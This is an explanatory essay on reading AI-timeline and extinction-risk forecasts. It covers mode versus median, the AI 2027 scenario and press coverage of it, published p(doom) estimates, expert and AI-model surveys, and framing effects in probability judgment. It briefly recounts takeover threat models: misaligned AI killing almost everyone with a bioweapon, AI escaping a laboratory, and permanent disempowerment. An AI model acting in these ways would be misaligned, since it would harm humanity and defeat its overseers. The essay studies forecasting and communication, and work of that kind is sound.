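P(extinction in year n) = 0.99ⁿ⁻¹ × 0.01

P(extinction by the end of year n) = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

| Year | Extinction in that year | Extinction by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 0.91% | 9.6% |
| 50 | 0.61% | 39.5% |
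| 69 | 0.50% | 50.0% |
| 100 | 0.37% | 63.4% |
| 200 | 0.14% | 86.6% |

If humanity faces a constant 1% risk of extinction each year, next year is the most likely year for extinction, because humanity can die out in a later year only if it survives all the years before. But the median time to extinction is about 69 years and the mean is 100 years. Someone who believes these numbers can truthfully say that next year is the most likely year for extinction while being 99% sure that humanity will survive it.

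*Most likely is not likely*, a post from the blog Telescopic Turnip, makes the same point with a 120-sided die. A player rolls it until it shows a one. The most likely number of rolls is one, but the chance of that is 1 in 120, or 0.8%. The median is 83 rolls.

The post also discusses the doomsday argument, which tries to estimate how long humanity will last from the fact that we are alive now. If humanity lasts another three billion years, we are among the very first humans, which would be a surprising coincidence, whereas our position is unremarkable if humanity lasts only a few more centuries. According to the post, the argument shows that some fairly near date, such as the year 9000, is the most likely one for extinction, but any particular year is still very improbable.

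That is true of single years, but people usually state the doomsday argument as a cumulative probability. If a person's place in the order of all human births is equally likely to be anywhere, there is a 95% chance that she is not in the first 5%. In that case, the total number of humans who will ever live is less than 20 times the number born so far. On the same assumption, the most likely single total is the number already born, the median is twice that number, and the mean is infinite. The most likely total is improbable, but that does not change the 95% figure. To challenge the figure, a critic has to dispute the assumption that a person's place in the order is random.

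### How *AI 2027* got its date

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a detailed story in which AI systems take over coding in early 2027, speed up AI research, and reach superintelligence about a year later. It has two endings. In one, companies keep racing, and misaligned AI systems kill almost everyone with a biological weapon in 2030. In the other, the leading company slows down, switches to safer methods, and humanity survives.

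Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario. His median was 2027 when the team started writing. By publication in April 2025, it was 2028, and his co-author Eli Lifland's was 2031. Scott Alexander, another co-author, explained in *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that the team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's modal prediction and because changing it would have been annoying. Alexander suggested treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which implies about a one in five chance of events moving at least that quickly.

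AI 2027 presented 2027 as about the most likely year, but its authors thought the real date would probably be later. Many readers noticed only the title. In November 2025 the team added a note near the top of the web page saying that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were somewhat later.

### What the newspapers compared

The next month the AI Futures Project published its *AI Futures Model* (2025), which put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's earlier model had. Several newspapers reported this as a retreat. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity."

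*Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (AI Futures Project, 2026) lists mistakes in articles about the team's forecasts. Some articles implied that the team had been confident about 2027. Several compared the old mode with a new median or with a date from the new model. They also presented the default date on the model's website as Kokotajlo's view, although it came from Lifland's inputs. The team admitted that it had not reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently.

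The newspapers were right that the forecasts had moved later. Kokotajlo's median moved from 2028 to December 2030, or about two and a half years. Measuring from his mode, 2027, makes the change look a year longer. Comparing that mode with Lifland's new median of January 2035 suggests a delay of more than seven years, although Lifland's median moved by less than four.

The clarification also distinguishes a third figure, the date the model gives when the forecasters set every input to its median. To find the median date, they run the model many times with inputs drawn at random from the ranges they consider plausible, then take the date by which half of the runs have reached the milestone. The two dates can differ considerably.

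A simple model in the AI Futures Project's August 2026 update can show why. Its main quantity is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. The model assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate until AI systems can replace the engineers. Kokotajlo's median inputs were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months, and a required uplift of 20:

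months needed = doubling time × log₂(19 / (present uplift − 1))

With his medians, this comes to about 21 months, or May 2028. Suppose the present uplift is equally likely to be 1.2, 2 or 3, and the doubling time is equally likely to be 4, 5 or 10 months. The median inputs are still 2 and 5, which give 21 months. But the nine possible combinations range from 13 to 66 months, with a median of 26. The median is later because a value that delays the date for one input outweighs a value that brings it forward for the other. An uplift of 1.2 with a doubling time of 4 months takes 26 months, and an uplift of 3 with a doubling time of 10 months takes 32. If only one input were uncertain, the median inputs would give the median outcome.

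### From 2030 back to 2027

The authors' forecasts have since moved earlier again. The table gives their medians for Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), their term for AI that can match or beat the best human specialists in almost every kind of mental work. The earliest entries come from looser statements about similar milestones.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
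| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributed the April change mainly to faster progress in coding than the authors had expected. Their forecasts moved slightly earlier again in August. But a reader of the project's update noticed that Kokotajlo's most likely year had moved a year later, from 2027 to 2028, while his median had moved about half a year earlier, to November 2028. This can happen when probability moves into 2028 from the years on both sides, and a journalist could have reported it as either a delay or an acceleration.

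The largest change came in November 2026. METR, an organization that measures AI capabilities, had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speedup. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their model's most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by November.

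All the authors now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They give TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Both forecasts assume nobody deliberately slows AI development by much.

If a forecaster gives one year a probability above one half, that year is both her mode and her median. The confusion between the two therefore disappears for the AI researcher milestone. It remains for TED-AI, because anyone at the lower end of the authors' range has a median after 2027.

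Other forecasters are less sure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline when it is only a possibility. The original authors also warn that they published quickly and may have made modeling errors. One of their simpler methods gives July or September 2027, depending on whether they allow for uncertainty in the inputs. That choice matters much less here than whether the trend continues.

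### A milestone is not an extinction date

All of these dates are for AI milestones. Mowshowitz lists other things people mean by a timeline, including the time until AI has a given effect on the physical world, until human decisions can no longer change the course of events, until AI systems are visibly in charge, and until everyone is dead. Even in *AI 2027*, the deaths come about two years after superintelligence, and only in one of the two endings.

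A forecaster needs at least one more probability to get from a milestone to extinction. Suppose she gives TED-AI a 60% chance of arriving before 2030, and thinks it will cause extinction within ten years in 20% of those cases. This adds 12 percentage points to her probability of extinction by 2040.

A forecaster may not have a median date for extinction. If she thinks there is a 20% chance that AI ever causes it, her cumulative probability never reaches 50%. She can still have a most likely year, perhaps 2033 at 1.5%. A headline that gave only that year would leave out her belief that AI will probably not cause extinction.

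### Whether the title misleads

Some readers objected to naming the scenario after a modal year. They thought that if Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, the team should have chosen 2029 or 2030. One critic feared that if 2027 passed uneventfully, people would dismiss the team as cranks and ignore the rest of the warning.

One of the authors replied that a modal year is a fair choice if it lies roughly between the 15th and 85th percentiles of the forecast and the authors are open about it. The team also had practical reasons. The scenario was supposed to express Kokotajlo's view, and moving a nearly finished story by a year would have taken a lot of work. Another defender compared using a modal year to planning a project. The steps you write out might add up to four months, but the estimate might rise to six once you allow for delays you can't identify in advance. The four-month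 version is easier for others to follow and criticize, because a writer can't describe a delay without choosing a particular one.

These are good reasons for setting the story in 2027, but they are weaker reasons for the title, since many people who hear the title never see the medians. According to the latest forecasts, 2027 is less likely to be uneventful, but that doesn't make the title any clearer about what the authors believed in 2025.

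Lifland described the wider trade-off in episode *50* of AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research. The team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail. Making a claim more specific makes it less likely to be true, but gives people something to disagree with. For example, the team had to choose a goal for the AI systems in the story, and Lifland recalled giving that goal a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%.

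The goals also raised the problem of how to divide up the possibilities. If a writer divides them finely enough, a well-aligned AI system can be the most likely single case, because the probability of misalignment is split among many versions. The team thought misalignment was the more probable outcome overall in the circumstances of the story, so it settled on misalignment first and then picked one of the likelier versions.

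A detailed scenario can also be useful when its date is wrong, because its specific predictions can be checked against events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's numerical predictions with events and found that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%. At 65%, the rise from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of taking place within 2027.

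### Choosing the likeliest next event

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the scenario one period at a time, each following from the last, then discarded it and started over. Critics of this approach point out that always choosing the most likely next event may not produce the most likely history.

Suppose there is a 60% chance that AI progress speeds up next year and a 40% chance that it stays steady. If it speeds up, a ban, a war or an economic boom will follow the year after, each equally likely. If it stays steady, it will also stay steady the year after. A writer who picks the most likely event each year will choose a speedup and then one of the three events that could follow it, a history with a probability of 20%. The most likely whole history is two steady years, with a probability of 40%.

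The method can also give a date that is too early, even when it finds the most likely history. Suppose researchers have to solve three problems in turn, and each takes one year with probability 60% or five years with probability 40%. The most likely time for each is one year, so the writer puts the solution three years away. That history is more likely than any other, but its probability is only 21.6%. The median is seven years, because it is quite likely that at least one problem will take five. In general, a step that goes badly can add much more time than a step that goes well can save.

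Lifland raised a related problem, which is that a story written by choosing the most likely next step leaves out surprises. If an extraordinary event has a 3% chance of happening each month, it probably won't happen in any given month, so the writer never includes it. Yet the chance of at least one such event over the 33 months from April 2025 to the end of 2027 is 63%. With ten independent kinds of event like this, a forecaster should expect about ten surprises, but the story would contain none. Lifland thinks *AI 2027* probably had too few, although each one the team added would have given critics another improbable detail to attack.

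The team applied the rule flexibly and also considered whether the story as a whole was plausible. It included some technical breakthroughs that were each unlikely to come so soon, because it expected that some would. Other writers can do this more deliberately by first estimating the totals they care about, such as the number of major surprises or the length of the whole process, and then choosing events that fit.

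### Checking a forecast that names a year

- What happens in that year? An AI system that can do a job, a company that uses it, and a disaster that follows may be years apart.
- Is the year a mode, a median, or the deadline for some other probability? Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, writes that Kokotajlo "expects superintelligence next year", but the probability he reports is above 50% for AI better than any human expert before 2029. That could be true of someone who thinks 2028 is more likely than 2027.
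- How much probability is there on earlier and later dates? In the same debate, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance of such AI before 2029, although his median for full automation was 2040. Someone who heard only "2040" would not guess that he took the next two years so seriously.
- Is it a person's forecast or a model's output? In January 2026 Lifland's median for automated coding was about a year and a half later than his model's, and his median for TED-AI was about a year and a half earlier.
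- What does the forecast assume? Before August 2026 the AI Futures Project had not been clear about whether its dates allowed for governments slowing AI down. If a milestone has a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 without a slowdown, and there is a 30% chance of a slowdown that would rule 2027 out, the overall chance is 42%.
- If the date has changed, are both figures from the same person, for the same event, and of the same kind?
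- Do the dates fit together? The reader of the August update also noticed that Kokotajlo's median for a Superhuman AI Researcher was December 2028, a month after his median for TED-AI. If the AI researcher has to come first, its median can't be the later of the two.

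## Reading published estimates of extinction risk

A percentage can be as ambiguous as a date. "There is a 25% chance of doom" omits most of what a reader needs to compare it with someone else's 10%. Five questions help recover the missing information, or show that the speaker never gave it:

1. Which outcome does the number cover? It could be the death of every human, the death of a tenth of them, or a permanent loss of control.
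2. By when? The deadline may be a calendar year, or the clock may start at some event, such as the arrival of powerful AI.
3. What does the number assume? A person's risk "without a slowdown" is usually higher than the same person's overall risk.
4. Whose number is it? It may be one person's credence or the middle answer of a group, and then it matters who chose the group.
5. Does it reveal anything about the most likely world? Usually it doesn't, because the number is a total and the speaker rarely lists the worlds that went into it.

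### Hubinger's "more than 10%"

On September 8, 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote on X that "AI could kill all humans" and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reprinted the exchange.

This is clearer than most such statements. The outcome is extinction, the deadline is September 2036, and the number is his own credence. He attached no condition, so the number should already allow for whatever safety work and regulation he expects. According to GDN Online, he called the risk from existing models low and did not explain how future ones might kill everyone, so readers can't tell from his statement which world he considers most likely.

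"More than 10%" is only a lower limit. Suppose his actual figure is 15%. Survival until 2036 then has a probability of 85% and is the most probable outcome. Humanity probably also survives in the most likely world, but that depends on how the 85% divides. If it consists of five worlds at 17% each, each of them is more likely than any world that ends in extinction. If it consists of ten worlds at 8.5% each, and a single kind of AI takeover accounts for the whole 15%, the most likely world ends in extinction.

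Two of his colleagues made claims that night that are easy to confuse with his. Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade", without giving a probability. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)" within a few years. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes Hubinger correctly but then restates his claim as a greater than 10% chance by 2030. If the risk were the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years would mean only about a 4.4% chance by the end of 2030, and less if the danger grows as AI improves.

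### Amodei's 25%

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at a conference in September 2025 that there was "a 25% chance that things go really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well". Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reported that he was answering a question about his p(doom), a term he said he hated. The article defined p(doom) as the probability that AI destroys humanity, but Axios' post about the interview, reproduced in TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'*, described the question as one about AI ending in disaster. Amodei's answer did not mention extinction or a date.

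A year later, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) cited the Axios article for the claim that Amodei had estimated a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades. Although the institute specializes in such estimates, it added an outcome and a deadline that he had not given.

If extinction counts as things going really badly, Amodei's probability of extinction is at most 25%, and could be 20% or 2%. His two figures add up to 100%, which leaves no probability for a merely disappointing future, so he was probably speaking loosely. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) describes his estimate more carefully, as a 10% to 25% chance of a catastrophic outcome.

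The 2025 Axios article also quotes Elon Musk as saying "Most likely it'll be good." He seems to mean that a good outcome is more probable than a bad one, which fits with his having put his p(doom) as high as 20%. He was not describing a particular course of events.

### A coin toss with a condition

*AI Researcher Warns Humanity Faces a 'Coin Toss' on Survival by 2030* (Faisal, 2026) reports on an open letter that Nikola Jurkovic, a researcher at METR, wrote to his family in November 2026. Jurkovic gave roughly even odds that "humanity is destroyed or disempowered before the end of 2030", assuming no substantial, deliberate slowdown of AI development. The word "survival" in the headline is wrong, because people could survive and still be disempowered.

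The condition attached to an estimate matters too. Suppose someone agrees with Jurkovic's 50%, but thinks there is a 30% chance of a slowdown that would cut the risk to 10%. Her overall risk is 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 10%, or 38%. If she also thinks that a third of the bad futures kill everyone, her probability of extinction by 2030 is about 13%, so she expects humanity to survive even though she agrees with everything in Jurkovic's sentence.

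### One forecaster, several answers

Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, published an unusually complete set of estimates in 2023. They are now history, but they show how much the choice of outcome matters. He put the probability of an AI takeover at 22%. He gave 20% to most humans dying within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labor obsolete, and 46% to humanity irreversibly messing up its future in that period. He also said that most humans would die because of a takeover in 11% of cases. Subtraction turns these totals into a list without overlaps:

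| What happens | Credence |
|---|---|
| AI takes over and most people die | 11% |
| AI takes over and most people survive | 11% |
| No takeover, but most people die | 9% |
| No takeover and most people survive, but the future is irreversibly worse | 15% |
| None of these | 54% |

(The list assumes that every takeover happens within the ten years. Christiano told a reader that nearly all of his probability of takeover did.)

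Christiano thought humanity would probably avoid an AI takeover (78%) and that most people would probably survive (80%). He also thought humanity would probably avoid ruining its future, but gave this only a 54% chance. He warned that his answers changed from day to day and that he might say 33%, 50% or 66%, so on some days he would have called a ruined future the more probable outcome. One reader was surprised by the 46% chance of a ruined future, having thought Christiano's number was closer to 20%.

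None of his figures is a probability of extinction. By "most humans" he meant more than half, so his probability that everyone would die within the ten years was at most 20% and presumably lower.

Christiano also showed how much a condition can change an estimate. He put the probability of a takeover by AI systems that humans build at 15%, but at about 50% if nobody tried to prevent one. Another participant put the risk of disaster above 95% if society failed to respond effectively. Comparing that figure with Christiano's 15% would greatly exaggerate their disagreement. Even his 50% is not quite comparable, because the other participant assumed that people had tried measures that proved insufficient, which makes disaster likely almost by definition.

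Christiano sounds more worried in his recent statements but gives fewer numbers. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes him as seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that he expects humanity to lose control of superintelligence permanently if anyone builds it without more robust alignment, and that most people "could die" if that happens. The forecast of losing control is conditional and has a probability above one half, but he gives no probability that most people would then die.

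### What the 2026 panels asked

Three groups of forecasters gave estimates in 2026. The figures are medians.

| Who answered | Outcome | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts, May–June | AI causes a catastrophe in which more than 10% of people die within five years | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Four AI models, September 10 | AI causes a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of people | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
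| 59 leaders in AI safety and existential risk, February | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, from any cause | – | – | 25% |

The experts belong to the panel for a three-year survey described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. The panel also includes members of the public and superforecasters, people with exceptional records of predicting events. The four AI models make up the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), which the institute launched in September. According to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), AIRO runs every week, and each model searches the web, reads sources and gives reasons for its answer. The 59 leaders answered a survey before an invitation-only summit and agreed to make their answers public.

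None of the three groups was asked about extinction alone. The first two rows give an upper limit on its probability, because if AI kills everyone, it kills more than 10% of people. They don't give an upper limit for existential catastrophe, since AI could permanently take control without killing many people. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses a separate term, "catastrophic", for harm to roughly a tenth of humanity that still allows recovery.

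The upper limit shows that Hubinger really disagrees with the typical expert on the panel. Extinction by 2036 would also count as a catastrophe by 2050, so his answer to the panel's question must be above 10%, more than five times the experts' 2%.

The gap between the experts' 5% and the summit's 25% is harder to interpret. One summit respondent put extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment was a significant possibility. Another did not count disempowerment if human preferences still strongly influenced the future. Some of the gap therefore comes from the question, and some comes from who was invited, since people who consider the risk tiny are unlikely to work on reducing it. One critic complained that the organizers had also favored people with particular views.

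The experts' answers depended heavily on how fast they assumed AI would improve. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a median of 1% for an AI catastrophe by 2050 if progress to 2030 is slow and AI remains a capable assistant. The median rises to 5% if progress is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. For a reader who expects rapid progress, the 5% is a better comparison for her own estimate than the 2%.

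The estimates depended even more on the size of the disaster. The same experts gave a 62% chance that AI will cause an event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. They gave a 50% chance that the event will come by 2035 if it happens by 2050, so the overall chance by 2035 is about 0.62 × 0.5, or 31%.

A separate study of 272 experts found a more than 10% chance of "catastrophic" outcomes if business continues as usual. *New paper*, the post announcing the study, counts more than a million deaths (about one person in 8,000) or more than $100 billion in losses as catastrophic, so the estimate isn't directly comparable to Hubinger's claim, although the two sound close.

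AIRO's figures also need a date. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) gives AIRO's estimate for 2050 as less than 5%, while the figure on September 10 was 6%. A later weekly run may explain the difference.

AI models now predict ordinary events about as well as the best human forecasters. Alexander (2026) says in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that researchers still need to learn how far this success carries over to less traditional questions. Questions about a catastrophe decades from now are very different from the ones that established the models' record.

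These surveys replace older ones that people still cite. In a 2022 tournament with 169 participants, no group's median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was above 4.75%. The participants answered before most of the recent progress in AI, so their estimates are a poor guide to what they would say today.

### What a group's middle answer means

The median answer in a survey gives a level of risk but does not show which world the group considers most likely. Each respondent combines many possible worlds into one number, so two people who both answer 25% may be worried about different worlds.

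The median of a group's estimates can be a figure that nobody in the group holds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an earlier project that brought together 22 people from two camps. The concerned camp put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the skeptical camp put it at 0.12%. If each camp had 11 members who all gave their camp's figure, the median would be about 10%, which no member would have given. If one skeptic switched to the concerned camp's figure, the median would rise to 20%.

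The mean and median can also be far apart. In the summit survey, the median was 25% but the mean was 34%, because nine of the 59 respondents gave answers of 70% or more. If those nine had all said 50%, the median would have stayed at 25%, while the mean would have fallen by at least three percentage points. The difference can go the other way. AIRO's four forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5% with a median of 6%, so the middle two must add up to 12% and the mean is 5.25%. There, one low answer pulls the mean down. (Which average is appropriate depends on whether the answers are opinions to combine or rival hypotheses to weigh, as with Bates's synthetic forecasts.)

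A large number of low estimates does not establish that the risk is low. Suppose 90 of 100 experts say 1% and the other 10 say 60%. The median is 1%, but this does not mean there is a 90% chance that the majority is right. All 90 may be relying on the same assumption, such as that AI progress will slow down, in which case they provide only one argument.

The same caution applies to high answers and to AI forecasters. AIRO's models probably learned from much of the same text, and they can find the expert panel's results through web search before answering. Agreement among them is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among four people who worked separately.

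### Numbers without data

Some critics think nobody should publish these numbers. Shendruk calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". Weather forecasts are based on physics and centuries of records, and estimates of the risk of flying on a hundred years of flights, but AI has never caused an extinction. She adds that combining many baseless numbers produces another baseless number.

Gold (2026) objects in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that most people who hear "10%" from the head of alignment science at Anthropic will assume it is an expert estimate, although no field has a record of predicting such events. Axios similarly wrote that 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty inside an AI company, but almost nobody would board a plane with those odds. Scribner reports that even Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who has put the risk at 10% to 20%, told CNN that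 anyone who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess".

There is also no good way to score these forecasts. Harford points out that the usual method is to define the event, set a deadline and wait, which doesn't work well when the event is human extinction. Survival would be only weak evidence about which forecasts were better. Suppose a reader trusts two forecasters equally, and one puts the risk of extinction by the deadline at 10% while the other puts it at 0.1%. If humanity survives, her confidence should fall from 50% to about 47% in the first forecaster and rise to about 53% in the second.

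The critics are right that these numbers are credences, not measurements, whatever the job title of the person giving them. But that doesn't make every number equally good, or mean that people can do without one. Shendruk wants the public to pay more attention to harms that AI is already causing, such as scams and accidents with self-driving cars. This is good advice if the chance of extinction is one in a million, but much less convincing if it is one in ten. The AI researcher Yann LeCun also considers any estimate a wild guess, yet Scribner quotes him comparing two probabilities, saying that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust".

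Institutions also need at least a rough number. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* notes that many frameworks for managing risk treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable", which would normally make preventive measures mandatory. IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports a survey on AI and national security that asked respondents to compare the probability of an AI catastrophe with a threshold of their own. A decision-maker using such a threshold only needs to know whether the risk exceeds it, but she still has to read the estimate correctly, including the period it covers.

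Harford thinks forecasts of smaller disasters may reveal something about the larger risks, and people would survive to check them. If no AI accident on the scale of 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage has happened by 2035, that will count slightly against experts who gave such an accident a 31% chance. But skill at predicting accidents may not carry over to predicting extinction, which could have quite different causes.

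Harford's other complaint is that even an accurate number may not be much help. He retells a story about a maker of mainframe computers that carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. Its planners never thought seriously about whether that power would come from mainframes or from laptops and game consoles, so a correct total would not have kept them from building the wrong machines. Similarly, a government that accepted Hubinger's 10% would still need to know which worlds make up that figure before it could decide whether to prepare for an engineered pathogen or an AI system that escapes its developers' control.

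## Stating an estimate so that it is not misheard

A forecaster can publish the breakdown that such a government would need, but her wording will affect how likely extinction sounds even if her numbers stay the same. Experiments involving raffles, cookies and a hurricane map show that people often judge how likely an outcome is by comparing it with the most likely alternative, instead of with all the alternatives combined. Listing the parts of a risk can also make the whole risk seem larger or smaller.

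### Comparing with the strongest rival

*The Alternative-Outcomes Effect* (Windschitl and Wells, 1998) describes two raffles with ten tickets each. You hold three tickets in both, so your chance of winning is 30%. In the first raffle, seven other people hold one ticket each, and in the second, one person holds all seven. People tend to feel more hopeful in the first. Its probabilities are the same as those in the list with one survival scenario at 30% and seven extinction scenarios at 10% each.

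In the first experiment, participants imagined holding 21 of the 88 tickets for a $200 prize. Half read that five other guests held 14, 13, 15, 12 and 13 tickets, and the rest read that the five held 52, 6, 2, 2 and 5. The chance of winning is 23.9% in both cases. Some participants rated their chances in words and others in percentages.

| | Rivals hold 14, 13, 15, 12 and 13 | Rivals hold 52, 6, 2, 2 and 5 |
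|---|---|---|
| Average rating in words (0 is "impossible", 10 is "certain") | 6.1 | 5.3 |
| Average rating in percentages | 33% | 31% |

On the verbal scale, 5 means "as likely as unlikely" and 6 means "slightly likely". People who held more tickets than any rival therefore described a chance of less than one in four as better than even, although the percentages hardly changed.

This experiment was too small to show that words and percentages behave differently, but the next one did. A girl who wants a chocolate-chip cookie reaches without looking into a jar that holds two of them and seven other cookies. Participants rated her chance on a verbal scale at 3.1 when the other seven were all oatmeal and at 4.2 when the seven were all different kinds. The percentage estimates were 24% and 25%.

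The effect doesn't depend on bad arithmetic, since it also appeared in an experiment where the percentages were printed on a weather map. The map gave a coastal town a 27% chance of being struck by a hurricane. People were more concerned when six other stretches of coast had at most 17% each than when one other stretch had 70% (7.0 against 6.1 on a nine-point scale), but they were no more inclined to flee. The effect did influence a choice about money. Eighty people chose between two raffles, each with 25 slots and a $20 prize. In one, a single person held seven slots, and 65% chose the other, although a slot was worth the same in both.

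Windschitl and Young (2001), in *The Influence of Alternative Outcomes on Gut-Level Perceptions of Certainty*, asked 96 students for their gut feelings about 20 raffles. In one group of raffles, the student always held 14 of 39 tickets, while the rivals either held five each or included one who held 13 or 20. In raffles like these, students felt best when the rivals were evenly matched, worse when one rival came close to them, and worst when one rival was ahead. The size of the strongest rival's share therefore mattered even when the student was still in the lead.

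*The Dud-Alternative Effect in Likelihood Judgment* (Windschitl and Chambers, 2004) reports six experiments in which adding implausible alternatives often made the main outcome seem more likely, because it looked strong by comparison. The effect appeared when people rated likelihood in words or placed bets, but not when they gave percentages, and it was larger when they had to hurry. Describing one serious path to extinction and then adding a few far-fetched ways to survive, such as rescue by aliens, may therefore make extinction sound more likely than describing that path alone.

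### Small numbers that add up to a large one

Splitting an outcome into parts can also make the whole outcome seem less likely. Uma Karmarkar and Daniella Kupor named this the unlikelihood effect in a 2023 paper. UC San Diego's *The More Specifics People Have on Potential Dangers* describes an experiment in which 390 people read that everyone had a 58% chance of getting a flea bite that causes an infection. Those who also read a list of the types of flea responsible, with a probability for each, judged the infection less likely than those who saw only the total. Karmarkar and Kupor found the same pattern in 13 experiments, including some about pleasant outcomes such as winning money. They proposed that a series of low numbers makes people think the outcome is unlikely.

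*Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect* (Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves, 2024) offers a simpler explanation, that some people misread the numbers. It reanalyzes the original data and finds that in most of the experiments, the majority of people who saw a list still answered close to the correct total. A small group gave very low answers and pulled the average down. For example, someone who averages the seven flea probabilities instead of adding them gets about 8% instead of 58%.

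They then ran six experiments of their own. In the first, they repeated the flea scenario and asked people to explain their answers. Of those who saw only the total, 58%, 84% mentioned it, compared with 61% of those who saw the list. The list had no detectable effect on people who mentioned the total and a large effect on those who didn't. People may have made up their explanations afterward, so the next experiments changed the materials. Adding a pie chart cut the effect by about two thirds. The effect disappeared when people first solved a similar problem, working out how many residents of a town owned a car from the percentages who owned each brand.

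But confusion explains only part of the effect. In a scenario about vitamin deficiency, the text listed 21 percentages that added up to 96% but did not give the total. Only eight people who saw the list could report the total correctly afterward, and a pie chart reduced the effect by only a little more than a third. In a scenario about pollen, the effect appeared with just two percentages, 46% and 40%, and practice with a similar sum reduced it but did not eliminate it. Ingendahl and colleagues accept that low numbers may also have some direct influence of the kind Karmarkar and Kupor proposed.

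In the list with seven extinction scenarios at 10% each, survival seems likely because no single extinction scenario comes close to its 30%, and extinction seems unlikely because its probability is split into small numbers. Together, these effects may lead a listener to conclude that humanity will probably survive, although the probability of extinction is 70%. If survival were split into seven scenarios and extinction were the single 30% outcome, the same effects would make the listener too pessimistic.

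### Errors in the other direction

Dividing a risk into separate scenarios can also make it seem larger. Support theory, published by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler in 1994, generally predicts that people will judge an event more likely when someone lists the ways it could happen. Each item can remind them of a possibility they had overlooked. For instance, when a list that includes heart disease and respiratory cancer replaces "natural causes", natural causes seem more likely, so people judge death by accident less likely.

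The flea experiment also produced this error. A third group read the types of flea without any probabilities and judged the infection *more* likely than people who saw only the total did. Attaching a low probability to each type lowered the perceived risk.

Even without numbers, a list of ways an event could happen doesn't always raise the perceived risk. *Unpacking Unpacking* (Redden and Frederick, 2011) reports six studies in which such lists often made an event seem less likely, especially when people could already think of the details easily. In that case, the list adds no new information but makes the event more complicated to think about, which people take as a sign that it is unlikely.

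A detailed story can also seem more probable than a vaguer claim that includes it, an error called the conjunction fallacy. In the best-known example, from a 1983 paper by Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. When asked which was more probable, 85% chose "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" over "Linda is a bank teller." But every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the longer description can't be more probable.

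The same rule applies to scenarios about AI. "An AI system escapes from a laboratory, copies itself around the world and kills everyone with an engineered virus by 2050" can't be more probable than "AI kills everyone by 2050." The longer sentence may still seem more believable because it explains how the deaths would happen.

### Which error to expect

None of these experiments asked about AI. Applying them to extinction means generalizing from cookies and fleas to a subject that people know less about and care about more. The results do suggest what would determine the direction of the error:

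- **Numbers.** A list of ways to die without probabilities will probably make extinction seem more likely. A low probability beside each one will probably make it seem less likely.
- **The total.** Listeners who lose track of the total are the ones most likely to underestimate a risk that someone has split up.
- **What the listener already knows.** An AI researcher has heard of most of the paths, so a list may add nothing but complexity. A newcomer may learn from it that there are more paths than she thought.
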